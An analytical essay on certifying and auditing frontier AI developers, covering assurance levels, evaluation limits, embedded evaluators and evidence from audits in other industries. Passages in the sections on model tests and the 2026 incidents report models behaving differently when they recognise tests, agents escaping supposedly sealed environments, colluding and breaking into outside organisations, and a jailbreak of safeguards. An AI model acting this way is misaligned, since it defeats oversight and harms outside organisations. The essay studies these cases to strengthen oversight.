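The case for relying on accreditation is much weaker for tests of what a frontier model can do. The CCRA had competent laboratories, approved certification bodies and a single standard, yet its members stopped recognising deeper evaluations where they had no shared tests. Frontier AI mostly lacks shared tests, so accredited laboratories could disagree about whether a model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon, and accreditation would not show which was right. Faveri and colleagues sensibly schedule standards before cross-border integration, but five years is a long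 time for a method to stay useful when developers rewrite their policies several times a year.

The failure over electrical safety also suggests that a regulator may accept that foreign assessors are competent on paper and still refuse to depend on them, especially where a mistake could kill people. MDSAP avoided this problem by having regulators themselves approve the auditors. An AI network could do the same by giving regulators seats on the body that approves assessors and making accreditation a minimum requirement. This would be slower than adding AI to the existing networks, but a health ministry would have more reason to accept the results.

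### Conditions for accepting a foreign assessment

Four arrangements are too few to show that any condition is necessary, but they suggest what a health ministry should look for before it accepts a foreign audit of a frontier developer.

The ministry and the foreign assessors need comparable rules for deciding whether a company complies, but they do not need identical requirements. MDSAP's regulators combined their different requirements into one audit, while the CCRA's members had a common standard and still needed profiles that specified the tests. If the ministry requires protection against a well-funded criminal group, it should agree with the assessors on what the simulated attackers may do and how long they have, because otherwise two reports with the same heading may describe very different attacks.

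The ministry also has to trust whoever checks the assessors. Peer evaluation may be enough for an audit of staff vetting, where mistakes are fairly easy to notice and correct. For a test that could decide whether a dangerous model goes on sale, the ministry would have good reason to want its own country's experts to help approve the laboratory, and to see some of the underlying evidence.

A limited scope makes both of these easier. European governments kept full recognition for smart cards when they could not keep it for everything, and the telecommunications annex could go ahead without the one on electrical safety. Waiting to accept everything at once might take the ministry a very long time. It could instead begin by accepting foreign audits of access controls and incident reporting, then add particular model tests as laboratories show that they get similar results on the same model.

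Finally, the ministry should keep a limited right to refuse audits. A developer that cannot predict whether the ministry will accept an audit has little reason to pay for one. The FDA's practice during the MDSAP pilot suggests a reasonable compromise, in which the ministry could promise to accept routine audits from approved assessors and reserve its own inspections for the most dangerous models and for specific concerns, such as a suspected theft of weights. To alert the ministry to such cases quickly, assessors should have to report serious findings within days and tell every participating government when they suspend a certificate.

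## What can a certificate establish about a frontier AI developer?

Before a health ministry accepts a foreign audit of a frontier developer, it needs to know what the auditors examined. They might have looked at how the company manages risk, one of its processes, a particular version of a model, or the finished product that the ministry's staff will use. Even an accurate certificate for one of these can provide very little evidence about the others.

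| Object | What a certificate would mean | Evidence | When it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | The company has working procedures for finding and reducing AI risks | Policies, records, interviews with staff | Within about a year, or after a major reorganisation |
| Process, such as testing before release | The company followed its procedure for the releases that auditors examined | Test plans, logs, release decisions, some repeated tests | When the procedure changes or a new release goes unexamined |
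| Model at one version | This version stayed within stated limits on stated tests | Results with and without safeguards | After further training, or when people find ways to get more out of the model |
| Deployed product | The model met stated requirements with the filters, tools and settings that customers get | Tests of the live product, monitoring | When a filter, tool or setting changes, possibly within days |

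Auditors can properly certify a company's management system even if its newest model is dangerous, because they check that the company has a way of noticing danger, not that it has noticed this one. A process certificate is more specific and might confirm, for example, that the developer ran every required test before its last three releases. One can only infer that the developer will do the same before the next release, but the inference is fairly good if staff followed the procedure when a deadline was close.

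A certificate for one version of a model can become outdated even though the weights stay the same until somebody retrains it. Users may learn to get better results from the same weights a few months later, and then the old test results understate what the model can do. A certificate for the deployed product is closest to what the ministry wants to know, but it probably stays accurate for the shortest time.

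Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit can be right about what it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. A developer usually has many models, including research versions and previews for partners, and auditors may see only the best behaved. A model's settings may change after the audit. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may cause harm once other software lets it carry out long tasks. A company may also protect its public product well but leave its model weights poorly secured, and a thief who copied the weights could run them without the product's filters.

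They conclude that the most important level of analysis for auditors is the company as a whole. This seems right for severe risks, which may come from a model that no customer ever uses. It is less helpful to a ministry that wants to know whether a chatbot gives nurses correct drug doses.

### Certificates on offer now

The best-established certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001. The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2026) notes in slides from July 2026 that this standard lets companies select their own controls. This BSI is unrelated to the German authority with the same initials.

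Until July 2025, certifiers had a general standard for auditing management systems but none specific to AI. ISO (2025) then published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It covers auditors' technical competence, conflicts of interest, how long an audit should take, how to sample a company with several sites, and when to suspend a certificate. The rules on audit time are compulsory and come with worked examples, which should make it harder for certifiers to compete by offering very short audits. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), auditors need specific competence criteria because AI certification is a new market. BSI also presented the standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers.

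ISO/IEC 42006 should make certificates from different certifiers more comparable, but it does not change what ISO/IEC 42001 asks of a developer.

Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three more schemes that BSI launched on 14 October 2026. One assesses biometric systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that identify people at a distance or recognise emotions. BSI is seeking the official status it needs to certify these systems under the Act, so for now the service only helps companies prepare.

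In another scheme, BSI tests finished applications built on language models, including chatbots and summarisation tools. It can measure whether answers are correct, relevant, consistent with the facts and free of toxic language, and the customer receives an evaluation of the application's strengths and weaknesses. Because BSI tests the application with the customer's own data, prompts and filters, the results describe the product in use better than a test of the underlying model would.

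The remaining scheme assesses how well a company manages the risks of a particular AI product or model. A company that passes receives a technical report, BSI's Mark of Trust and a certificate that refers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894. Both texts are only guidance, so BSI must have decided for itself what counts as a pass. A buyer should ask to see those criteria, since they cannot be inferred from the names of the two frameworks.

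Germany's TÜV testing organisations plan to offer three similar certifications for AI applications from 2027, according to ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. For one of them, assessors will examine the risks of a specific use, read the provider's documents and visit its premises to see how it limits those risks. The pilot partners included a state police force and a care advice service.

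These schemes leave out the severe risks that frontier safety frameworks mainly address. Neither Biometric Update nor ap Verlag mentions a test of whether a model can carry out major cyberattacks, escape human control, automate AI research or help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Nor do they mention a test of whether outsiders could steal its weights. BSI's risk management scheme could cover these risks if a developer had identified them, but the guidance behind it does not list them. A model could also do very well in BSI's application tests because it is accurate and thorough, and those qualities would make it more useful to an attacker too.

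### A proposal for auditing frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for filling this gap in January 2026. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and the others come from universities, research groups and organisations that test AI models. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking by third parties, who use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms from interacting with AI, such as emotional dependence.

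Their plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents and key staff | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | Possible now |
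| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; release decisions; past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems in areas outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models' internals and training data; any decision or process; all relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
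| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept the company's statements without checking them. They might conclude that they found no evidence, in three weeks of work, that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on what they have seen for themselves. They might report that they repeated the company's capability tests, got the same results, and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. They would also check that the model they examined is the one customers are using.

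At AAL-3, auditors could look into any part of the company and would probably notice a large undisclosed training run. But Brundage and colleagues say that someone who expected the company to cheat whenever it could would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant for someone with that level of distrust, and they suggest that governments might need it to check an agreement between the United States and China. They borrow the idea from arms control.

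The levels describe how much confidence to place in a conclusion, and the conclusion can be unfavourable. Auditors could establish at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The Common Criteria's assurance levels for IT products are similar, and buyers may mistake a higher number for a better grade in either scheme.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Large developers could easily pay this, so a shortage of qualified auditors is likely to be the bigger obstacle, since many experts own shares in the companies they would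 audit.

The plan also has gaps that its authors acknowledge. They want certificates to lapse automatically when something important changes, but there is no agreement yet on how much a model's abilities must change to count. Some of the technology that would let auditors test a model without either side exposing its secrets has worked only on small systems outside normal use. The plan also does not settle which developers need which level, beyond two general recommendations.

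Assurance levels could still be useful for mutual recognition, because a common baseline could specify a level for each requirement. The ministry might accept AAL-1 evidence about staff reporting channels but require AAL-2 evidence about the security of model weights.

### Why a passed model test is weak evidence

At every level, auditors rely partly on model tests. These are usually more informative when the model completes a dangerous task than when it doesn't, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Suppose a model completes 15% of a set of planning tasks when testers give it plain instructions, and 45% when they give it better tools and several attempts. A certificate based on the plain instructions would put the model well under a 30% limit, although a user with better tools and several attempts could get it to exceed that limit.

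Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to earlier work with OpenAI showing how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. This is a particular problem for tests of what a model tends to do, because a model that behaves well only under observation would pass them.

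A pass might then be only weak evidence that a model is safe, as an example with invented numbers shows. The ministry thinks there is a 20% chance that a model will misbehave seriously in use. A well-behaved model would pass the test 95% of the time, and a badly behaved one would pass 80% of the time because it often recognises the test. A pass would lower the ministry's estimate only to about 17%, while a failure would raise it to 50%.

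Tests also tend to cover dangers that are already known. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 published sets of safety tests and classified 170 as covering only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as fixed lists of harmful prompts. Only two were classified as searching for unforeseen dangers. Many of the tests concern toxic language, bias and similar harms, so the proportions may differ for developers' private tests of weapons or cyberattack risks.

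The scores are often hard to interpret as well. In 166 of the 210 cases, the main or only result was a pass rate or similar proportion. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their data, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused about 98% of requests in the self-harm category and 85% of those for sexual content. It therefore answered about seven times as large a share of the sexual requests. But these requests were also far more common, so by the proposed formula people would receive such answers more than 800 times as often. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from the formula.)

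This adjustment helps with common harms but is much less useful for biological weapons, where requests are presumably rare and one good answer to the wrong person could be enough to cause serious harm.

The version that outsiders test may not be the one that goes on sale. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute found a general way around its safeguards in six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. The institute could not properly test the final configuration, so buyers had only the company's account of the version they would use.

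Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results become more variable as testers move from a single model to a larger system and then to several agents working together. A certificate should therefore list the model's version, its safeguards, the tools it could use and how much effort testers put into bringing out its abilities. Otherwise a ministry cannot tell whether two passes mean the same thing.

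### What an auditor's sample can miss

Auditors of a process have a simpler problem: they cannot check everything. For example, a developer might run its models in 200 separate test environments, all of which should be sealed off from the internet, but misconfigure four of them. An auditor might then pick 20 at random and check each one perfectly.

The chance that all 20 come from the 196 sound environments is

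$$\frac{180}{200}\times\frac{179}{199}\times\frac{178}{198}\times\frac{177}{197}\approx 0.65.$$

Each fraction is the chance that one more of the four faulty environments is among the 180 the auditor doesn't check. So about 65% of the time, a competent and honest auditor would find nothing wrong. To bring the chance of missing all four below 5%, the auditor would need to check 105 environments, more than half of them.

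An auditor who samples 20 environments is much more likely to catch widespread carelessness than a single mistake. If 26 environments were misconfigured, the auditor would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. A clean sample is therefore decent evidence that the developer does not routinely misconfigure environments. But it is poor evidence that no environment is open, and one open environment may be enough for a capable model to reach the outside world.

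The developer could automatically check all 200 environments for this fault every day, and the auditor could verify that the check works. That would take less work than inspecting 105 by hand and would also cover environments that staff created after the audit. The check would find only faults its designers had thought of, so the auditor should still examine a few environments closely.

### Annual audits and embedded evaluators

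Brundage and colleagues suggest examining aspects of a developer that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. They would have auditors review major training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and use automatic monitoring for settings that change constantly. With an annual audit alone, a developer could train and release several models between audits without outside review.

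In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's, letting them observe training, speak with staff and see how the company builds and deploys its models. Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture already had a business partnership with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

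OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would begin the work, all with fairly narrow tasks. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce has six weeks to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

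In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo needs to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

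These limits matter because employees can point out problems that evaluators would not have thought to look for. The arrangements are still a clear improvement on testing a model from outside, because assessors can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

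Both companies had sought more control over publication during negotiations, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones.

thezvi also points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An ordinary audit would start there. The assessors' work resembles AAL-2 in its access to internal material, but it lacks AAL-2's broader view of how the company operates. It also won't give the health ministry anything it can easily compare with a certificate, since each assessor has a different task and different terms.

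Embedded evaluators cannot simply replace an annual audit, but they could make it much better if the auditor had access to their records and could ask them what had changed since the last visit. The audit would supply fixed requirements and a decision that a buyer can use, and the evaluators would be present if a model unexpectedly did something alarming between audits.

### The 2026 incidents

Two sets of incidents in 2026 began during cybersecurity tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tom's Guide described this as an attempt to cheat on the test, though METR thought the main aim was to learn how it was scored. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed and entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models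 breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributed the breaches to misconfigured evaluations going back to April.

Inspecting the test environments would probably have given an auditor the best chance of catching Anthropic's problem beforehand. A misconfigured environment is faulty before any model runs in it, so the auditor wouldn't need to predict what the model would do. But a small sample could easily have missed the fault, as in the example of the 200 environments, so an automatic check of every environment would have been a better safeguard.

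An ISO/IEC 42001 audit might have helped indirectly by revealing that nobody was responsible for checking whether tests were isolated. But the auditors could have certified a company that had a sensible written procedure and some records of following it, without examining the test environments. Tests of finished products, such as BSI's, would not have helped, because the failures occurred inside the developers' own testing. A test of hacking ability could have shown that a leak would be dangerous, but it could not have detected one.

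The failure at OpenAI was harder to foresee. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this. Inspectors might have found that the agents could communicate if they had thought to check.

Management decisions also played a part. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that OpenAI's employees made safety decisions throughout, including how to test and supervise an unreleased model of unknown capability, and how soon to resume work after only partly fixing the problem. Only an assessment of the organisation would examine such decisions. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state attorney general alleges the attack was one of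 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If that is true and several of the other incidents came before July, an evaluator with access to the incident records might have noticed a pattern and asked for the tests to stop.

Access would not have guaranteed this. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Embedded evaluators would have more time, but also many more tests to watch.

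A common baseline could require a developer to have someone outside the testing team confirm that each environment is sealed before an agent runs in it. It could also require the developer to report within days any contact with an outside system. These requirements would apply to unreleased models as well, since at both companies an unreleased model broke into someone else's computers.

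## Do certified organisations turn out to be safer?

Requirements like these are worth certifying only if certified companies behave differently from uncertified ones. Certification of AI developers is too new for us to tell whether these companies do, but other industries have long-running data on injuries, pollution and bad loans that can be used to compare the two groups.

### Workplace injuries

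OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety standard that came into effect in 1999, is closely related to ISO/IEC 42001. Both are management-system standards, so a certificate doesn't in itself show that few people get hurt. The newer ISO 45001 builds on OHSAS 18001.

Simply comparing injuries at certified and uncertified companies would be misleading, because companies decide whether to apply. A factory with a good safety record might apply because it expects to pass easily, and the certificate would then get credit for a record the factory already had. A dangerous factory might apply because its customers are worried, which could make the certificate look useless even if it helped.

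Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) tried to separate these effects in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* They combined 1995 to 2016 records from some of the world's largest certification bodies with official injury data for individual American workplaces. They matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that looked about equally likely to seek a certificate, then compared how injuries changed in the two groups.

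Suppose injuries per thousand workers fell from 50 to 36 at certified factories and from 52 to 47 at similar uncertified ones. The uncertified factories improved by 5, so the certified ones would probably have reached 45 without certification. Their actual rate of 36 is 20% lower. These rates are invented, but Viswanathan and colleagues also estimated a 20% reduction for all cases of injury and illness, and a 24% reduction for cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties.

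They also found that the standard attracted workplaces that had fewer injuries than comparable ones. A buyer who chooses a certified supplier benefits from both effects, because the supplier was probably safer to begin with and then improved. A government that made certification compulsory could hope for the 20% at most, because careful companies would no longer stand out by applying.

Even the 20% may be too high. If a new manager who cares about safety applies for the certificate and also replaces old machinery, this method counts the effect of the new machinery as an effect of the certificate.

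Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, found a much weaker connection among 5,147 Spanish firms, 1,898 of them certified. Certified firms averaged 54 minor accidents per thousand employees and uncertified firms 62, a gap that could have been due to chance. The gap became statistically significant once the researchers allowed for industry and size, but certification, industry and size together explained less than 5% of the variation in minor accidents.

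The figures for deaths look much worse. Certified firms had 0.586 fatal accidents per thousand employees, almost 13 times the rate for uncertified firms. However, these figures are averages of each firm's rate, so one death at a ten-person firm would add about 0.05 to the average for all 1,898 certified firms, more than the entire average of 0.046 for uncertified firms. A handful of deaths at small certified firms could produce most of the difference.

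The Spanish and American results conflict less than they seem to. Across 51 Spanish industries, certification was more common where accidents were more common, with a correlation of about 0.6. Dangerous industries may therefore seek certificates more often, even if the safer workplaces within each industry apply. Certified Spanish construction firms had 105 minor accidents per thousand employees, compared with 186 for uncertified firms, but the certified firms were also larger, and larger firms tend to have fewer accidents.

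The American study is better evidence of certification's effect because it followed injuries over time, while the Spanish survey collected data at a single point. Earlier results are mixed too. According to Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues, a study of 149 Spanish firms by Abad and colleagues found that certification reduced accidents, but a study of four Colombian petrochemical companies by Riaño-Casallas and colleagues found no reduction.

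It therefore seems reasonable to expect a good management-system standard to reduce everyday accidents moderately. There is no particular reason to expect the same percentage for AI. A health ministry worried about stolen model weights would also want more than a moderate reduction.

### Praise before an outbreak

The food industry has more experience of benchmarked certification than any other discussed here, but little evidence on outcomes. Verbruggen (2020), in *Private food safety standards, private law, and the EU*, wrote that no scientific evidence showed private standards make food safer. His source was a World Trade Organization paper from 2007, so his claim is weak evidence about more recent programmes.

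Illness is also hard to count, which makes it hard to tell whether certified factories cause less of it. Hoffmann and Harder (2010), in *Food Safety and Risk Governance in Globalized Markets*, cite an estimate of 76 million foodborne infections a year in the United States, but say that underreporting makes such figures quite uncertain.

In July 2011, an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, a "superior" rating and 96 points out of 100, according to Meat+Poultry's *Third party food safety audits under scrutiny*. The same auditing firm had also rated the farm's facility superior a year earlier. After the 2011 audit, melons from the farm caused a listeria outbreak that infected 146 people in 28 states and killed 30 of them.

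Congressional investigators looked into the audit, which Bio Food Safety carried out as a subcontractor of Primus Labs (Food Safety News, *Congressional Probe Finds Many to Blame for Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak*). Bio Food Safety gave the farm near-perfect marks despite finding three major deficiencies, according to SEJ's *Inspectors Ignored FDA Guidance Before Listeria Outbreak, Report Finds*. A total score can hide a serious fault, much as an 80% pass mark can hide a missing requirement.

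The audit also left out the FDA's guidance on processing melons. This guidance was only a draft, and the FDA had no specific regulations for melons, according to CIDRAP's *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak*. The auditor could therefore ignore the best available advice without breaking a rule. In AP's *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012), a representative of an auditing company says that audits are not intended to help clients improve their food safety standards. Retailers often relied on audits to make sure food was safe, so they may have expected something the auditors weren't trying to provide.

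After the outbreak, Primus Labs and the FDA said that stores would require auditors to take environmental samples, for example by swabbing equipment for bacteria. CIDRAP also notes that many big retailers had begun testing the melons themselves. Both changes seem sensible, because a laboratory test can find listeria even when a building's paperwork is in order.

Auditors had likewise praised Peanut Corporation of America shortly before salmonella in its products killed people in 2008–09. It isn't clear whether either company's audits fell under a programme that GFSI recognised. If they did, GFSI's review of the programme failed to prevent very weak audits. If they didn't, the cases aren't evidence against benchmarking and may even support it, since GFSI has detailed rules on auditors' competence and supervision.

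Two disasters also can't show how often auditors make mistakes like these, because Congress doesn't investigate whether a farm deserved its score of 96 if nobody falls ill.

### What happens when the customer pays

Verbruggen describes a more general problem with food audits. A certification body that refuses a certificate may lose the customer to a competitor. Many food businesses see certification as a cost forced on them by others and want the cheapest certificate they can get, so a reputation for leniency can be good for a certifier's business.

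Credit rating agencies had similar incentives before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate how safe each bundle was. If an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. Scholl recounts this in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* to argue against licensed AI verifiers. The rating agencies had government certification, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten their survival.

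*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) mentions two studies that tested this more directly. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more where the agency that charged companies probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings of complex securities was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

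These results are what one would expect if payment distorts judgement, but the researchers did not control who paid whom, so the two agencies might have differed in other ways, such as their methods.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues were able to change who paid the auditors in a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Since 1996, plants that could cause a lot of pollution had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited in three seasons each year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

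The system's formal safeguards were respectable. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and an auditor who filed false reports could be struck off. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

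All 473 eligible plants in two regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, took part. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and chose 233 at random for a new one, which made four changes:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for proper measurements and a modest profit.
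- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. For suspended particles, an important air pollutant, auditors had reported only 7% of these plants above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had also placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. A made-up reading slightly under the limit was presumably safe, because it was legal without being suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

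The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new one, so the improvement can't be due entirely to better auditors joining the scheme. This suggests that a market can produce honest audits without unusually honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11.

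The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. These plants had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

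Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that these estimates rely on strong assumptions, and that the results might fade over time if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with auditors.

### Which change mattered

Plants under the new system got the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Two comparisons that weren't randomised give some hints. Reported pollution jumped at these plants when payment for accuracy began, and auditors working under the old system became more accurate after the colleges had rechecked one of their plants.

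The researchers argue that the changes depended on each other, which seems right. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business, even with some risk of a recheck. If nobody rechecked the readings, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers, or share the money with the plant. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements has a reason to skip them, whoever appoints the auditor.

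Qualifications, rotation every three years and the threat of losing certification did not stop auditors from misreporting more than a quarter of their readings. GFSI also has strict rules on auditors' qualifications, but it lets the factory choose and pay the certification body.

The experiment did not test unannounced audits. Auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. Only the repeat visits were unannounced.

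### Auditing a handful of developers

Frontier AI has far fewer companies to audit than Gujarat has factories. Suppose there are five developers and six organisations competent to audit them.

An outside body could still choose each developer's auditor. The main benefit is that a developer can't pick a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one, so the choice wouldn't have to be random. Excluding organisations that own shares in the developer or do other business with it might leave only one or two candidates anyway. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, as they surely would with a frontier developer. A fixed, non-renewable term of three years would be a reasonable compromise.

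Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods. This is a real drawback, but he also points out that auditors who compete for developers' business may compete mainly on speed and price. The outside body could encourage improvement by considering auditors' methods when it makes assignments.

Central payment is probably the easiest change to copy. Developers would pay into a fund according to a formula, and the fund would pay auditors a fee that didn't depend on what they found. The fee would have to cover the work. An audit that cost much less than a competent team's time should raise suspicion, as it did in Gujarat.

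Rechecks would need more adjustment. Rechecking one audit in five would cover only one developer a year, so it would be better to recheck a fifth of the work in every audit. A second team could inspect some of the same test environments or repeat some of the model tests on a saved copy of the model. In one way this is easier than rechecking factories in Gujarat, because a saved model stays the same, while a factory's pollution could change between visits.

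But if the second team gets a higher score on a test of dangerous capability, it may just be better at bringing out the model's abilities, and the first team may have been honest. Paying auditors to agree with each other could also discourage them from trying anything unusual, when the aim is to find unexpected dangers. Paying for accuracy would be better suited to questions with a definite answer, such as whether a test environment was connected to the internet. Unannounced visits would also help with such questions, but not much with a model test that takes weeks and needs the developer's cooperation.

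The threat of disqualification may be hardest to reproduce. In Gujarat, 42 auditing firms were working in the experiment's first year, so the regulator could do without one. If an AI regulator disqualified one of six auditors, it might have nobody left to audit a particular developer. Scholl says governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. A small market has some advantages, since each auditor has more reputation to lose, but Duflo and colleagues think recent American history shows that even very concentrated markets don't keep reports reliable without oversight.

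### Too few disasters to learn from

Researchers could measure the effect of OHSAS 18001 because workplace injuries are common, and the effect of honest audits in Gujarat because factories pollute every day. The worst outcomes that frontier safety frameworks address have not happened, and even if they did, learning from them would take a very long time.

Suppose that an uncertified developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that certification cuts this to 0.5%. If five certified developers operate for ten years, the chance of no catastrophe is

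$$0.995^{50}\approx 0.78.$$

If certification does nothing, the chance is

$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.61.$$

So a decade without a catastrophe would be likely whether or not certification works, and would be little evidence either way. Researchers would need a combined 4,700 years or so of operation from each group, certified and uncertified, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With five developers in each group, that would take more than 900 years, and about 70 catastrophes would be expected in that time on these assumptions.

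Researchers could instead study smaller, more frequent failures, such as misconfigured test environments, safeguards that outsiders get around, and agents that contact systems they shouldn't. This would produce results within a few years, although minor failures may have different causes from major ones. In the Spanish survey, certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents but more deaths. There were too few deaths to prove much, but looking only at minor accidents would not have revealed a possible problem.

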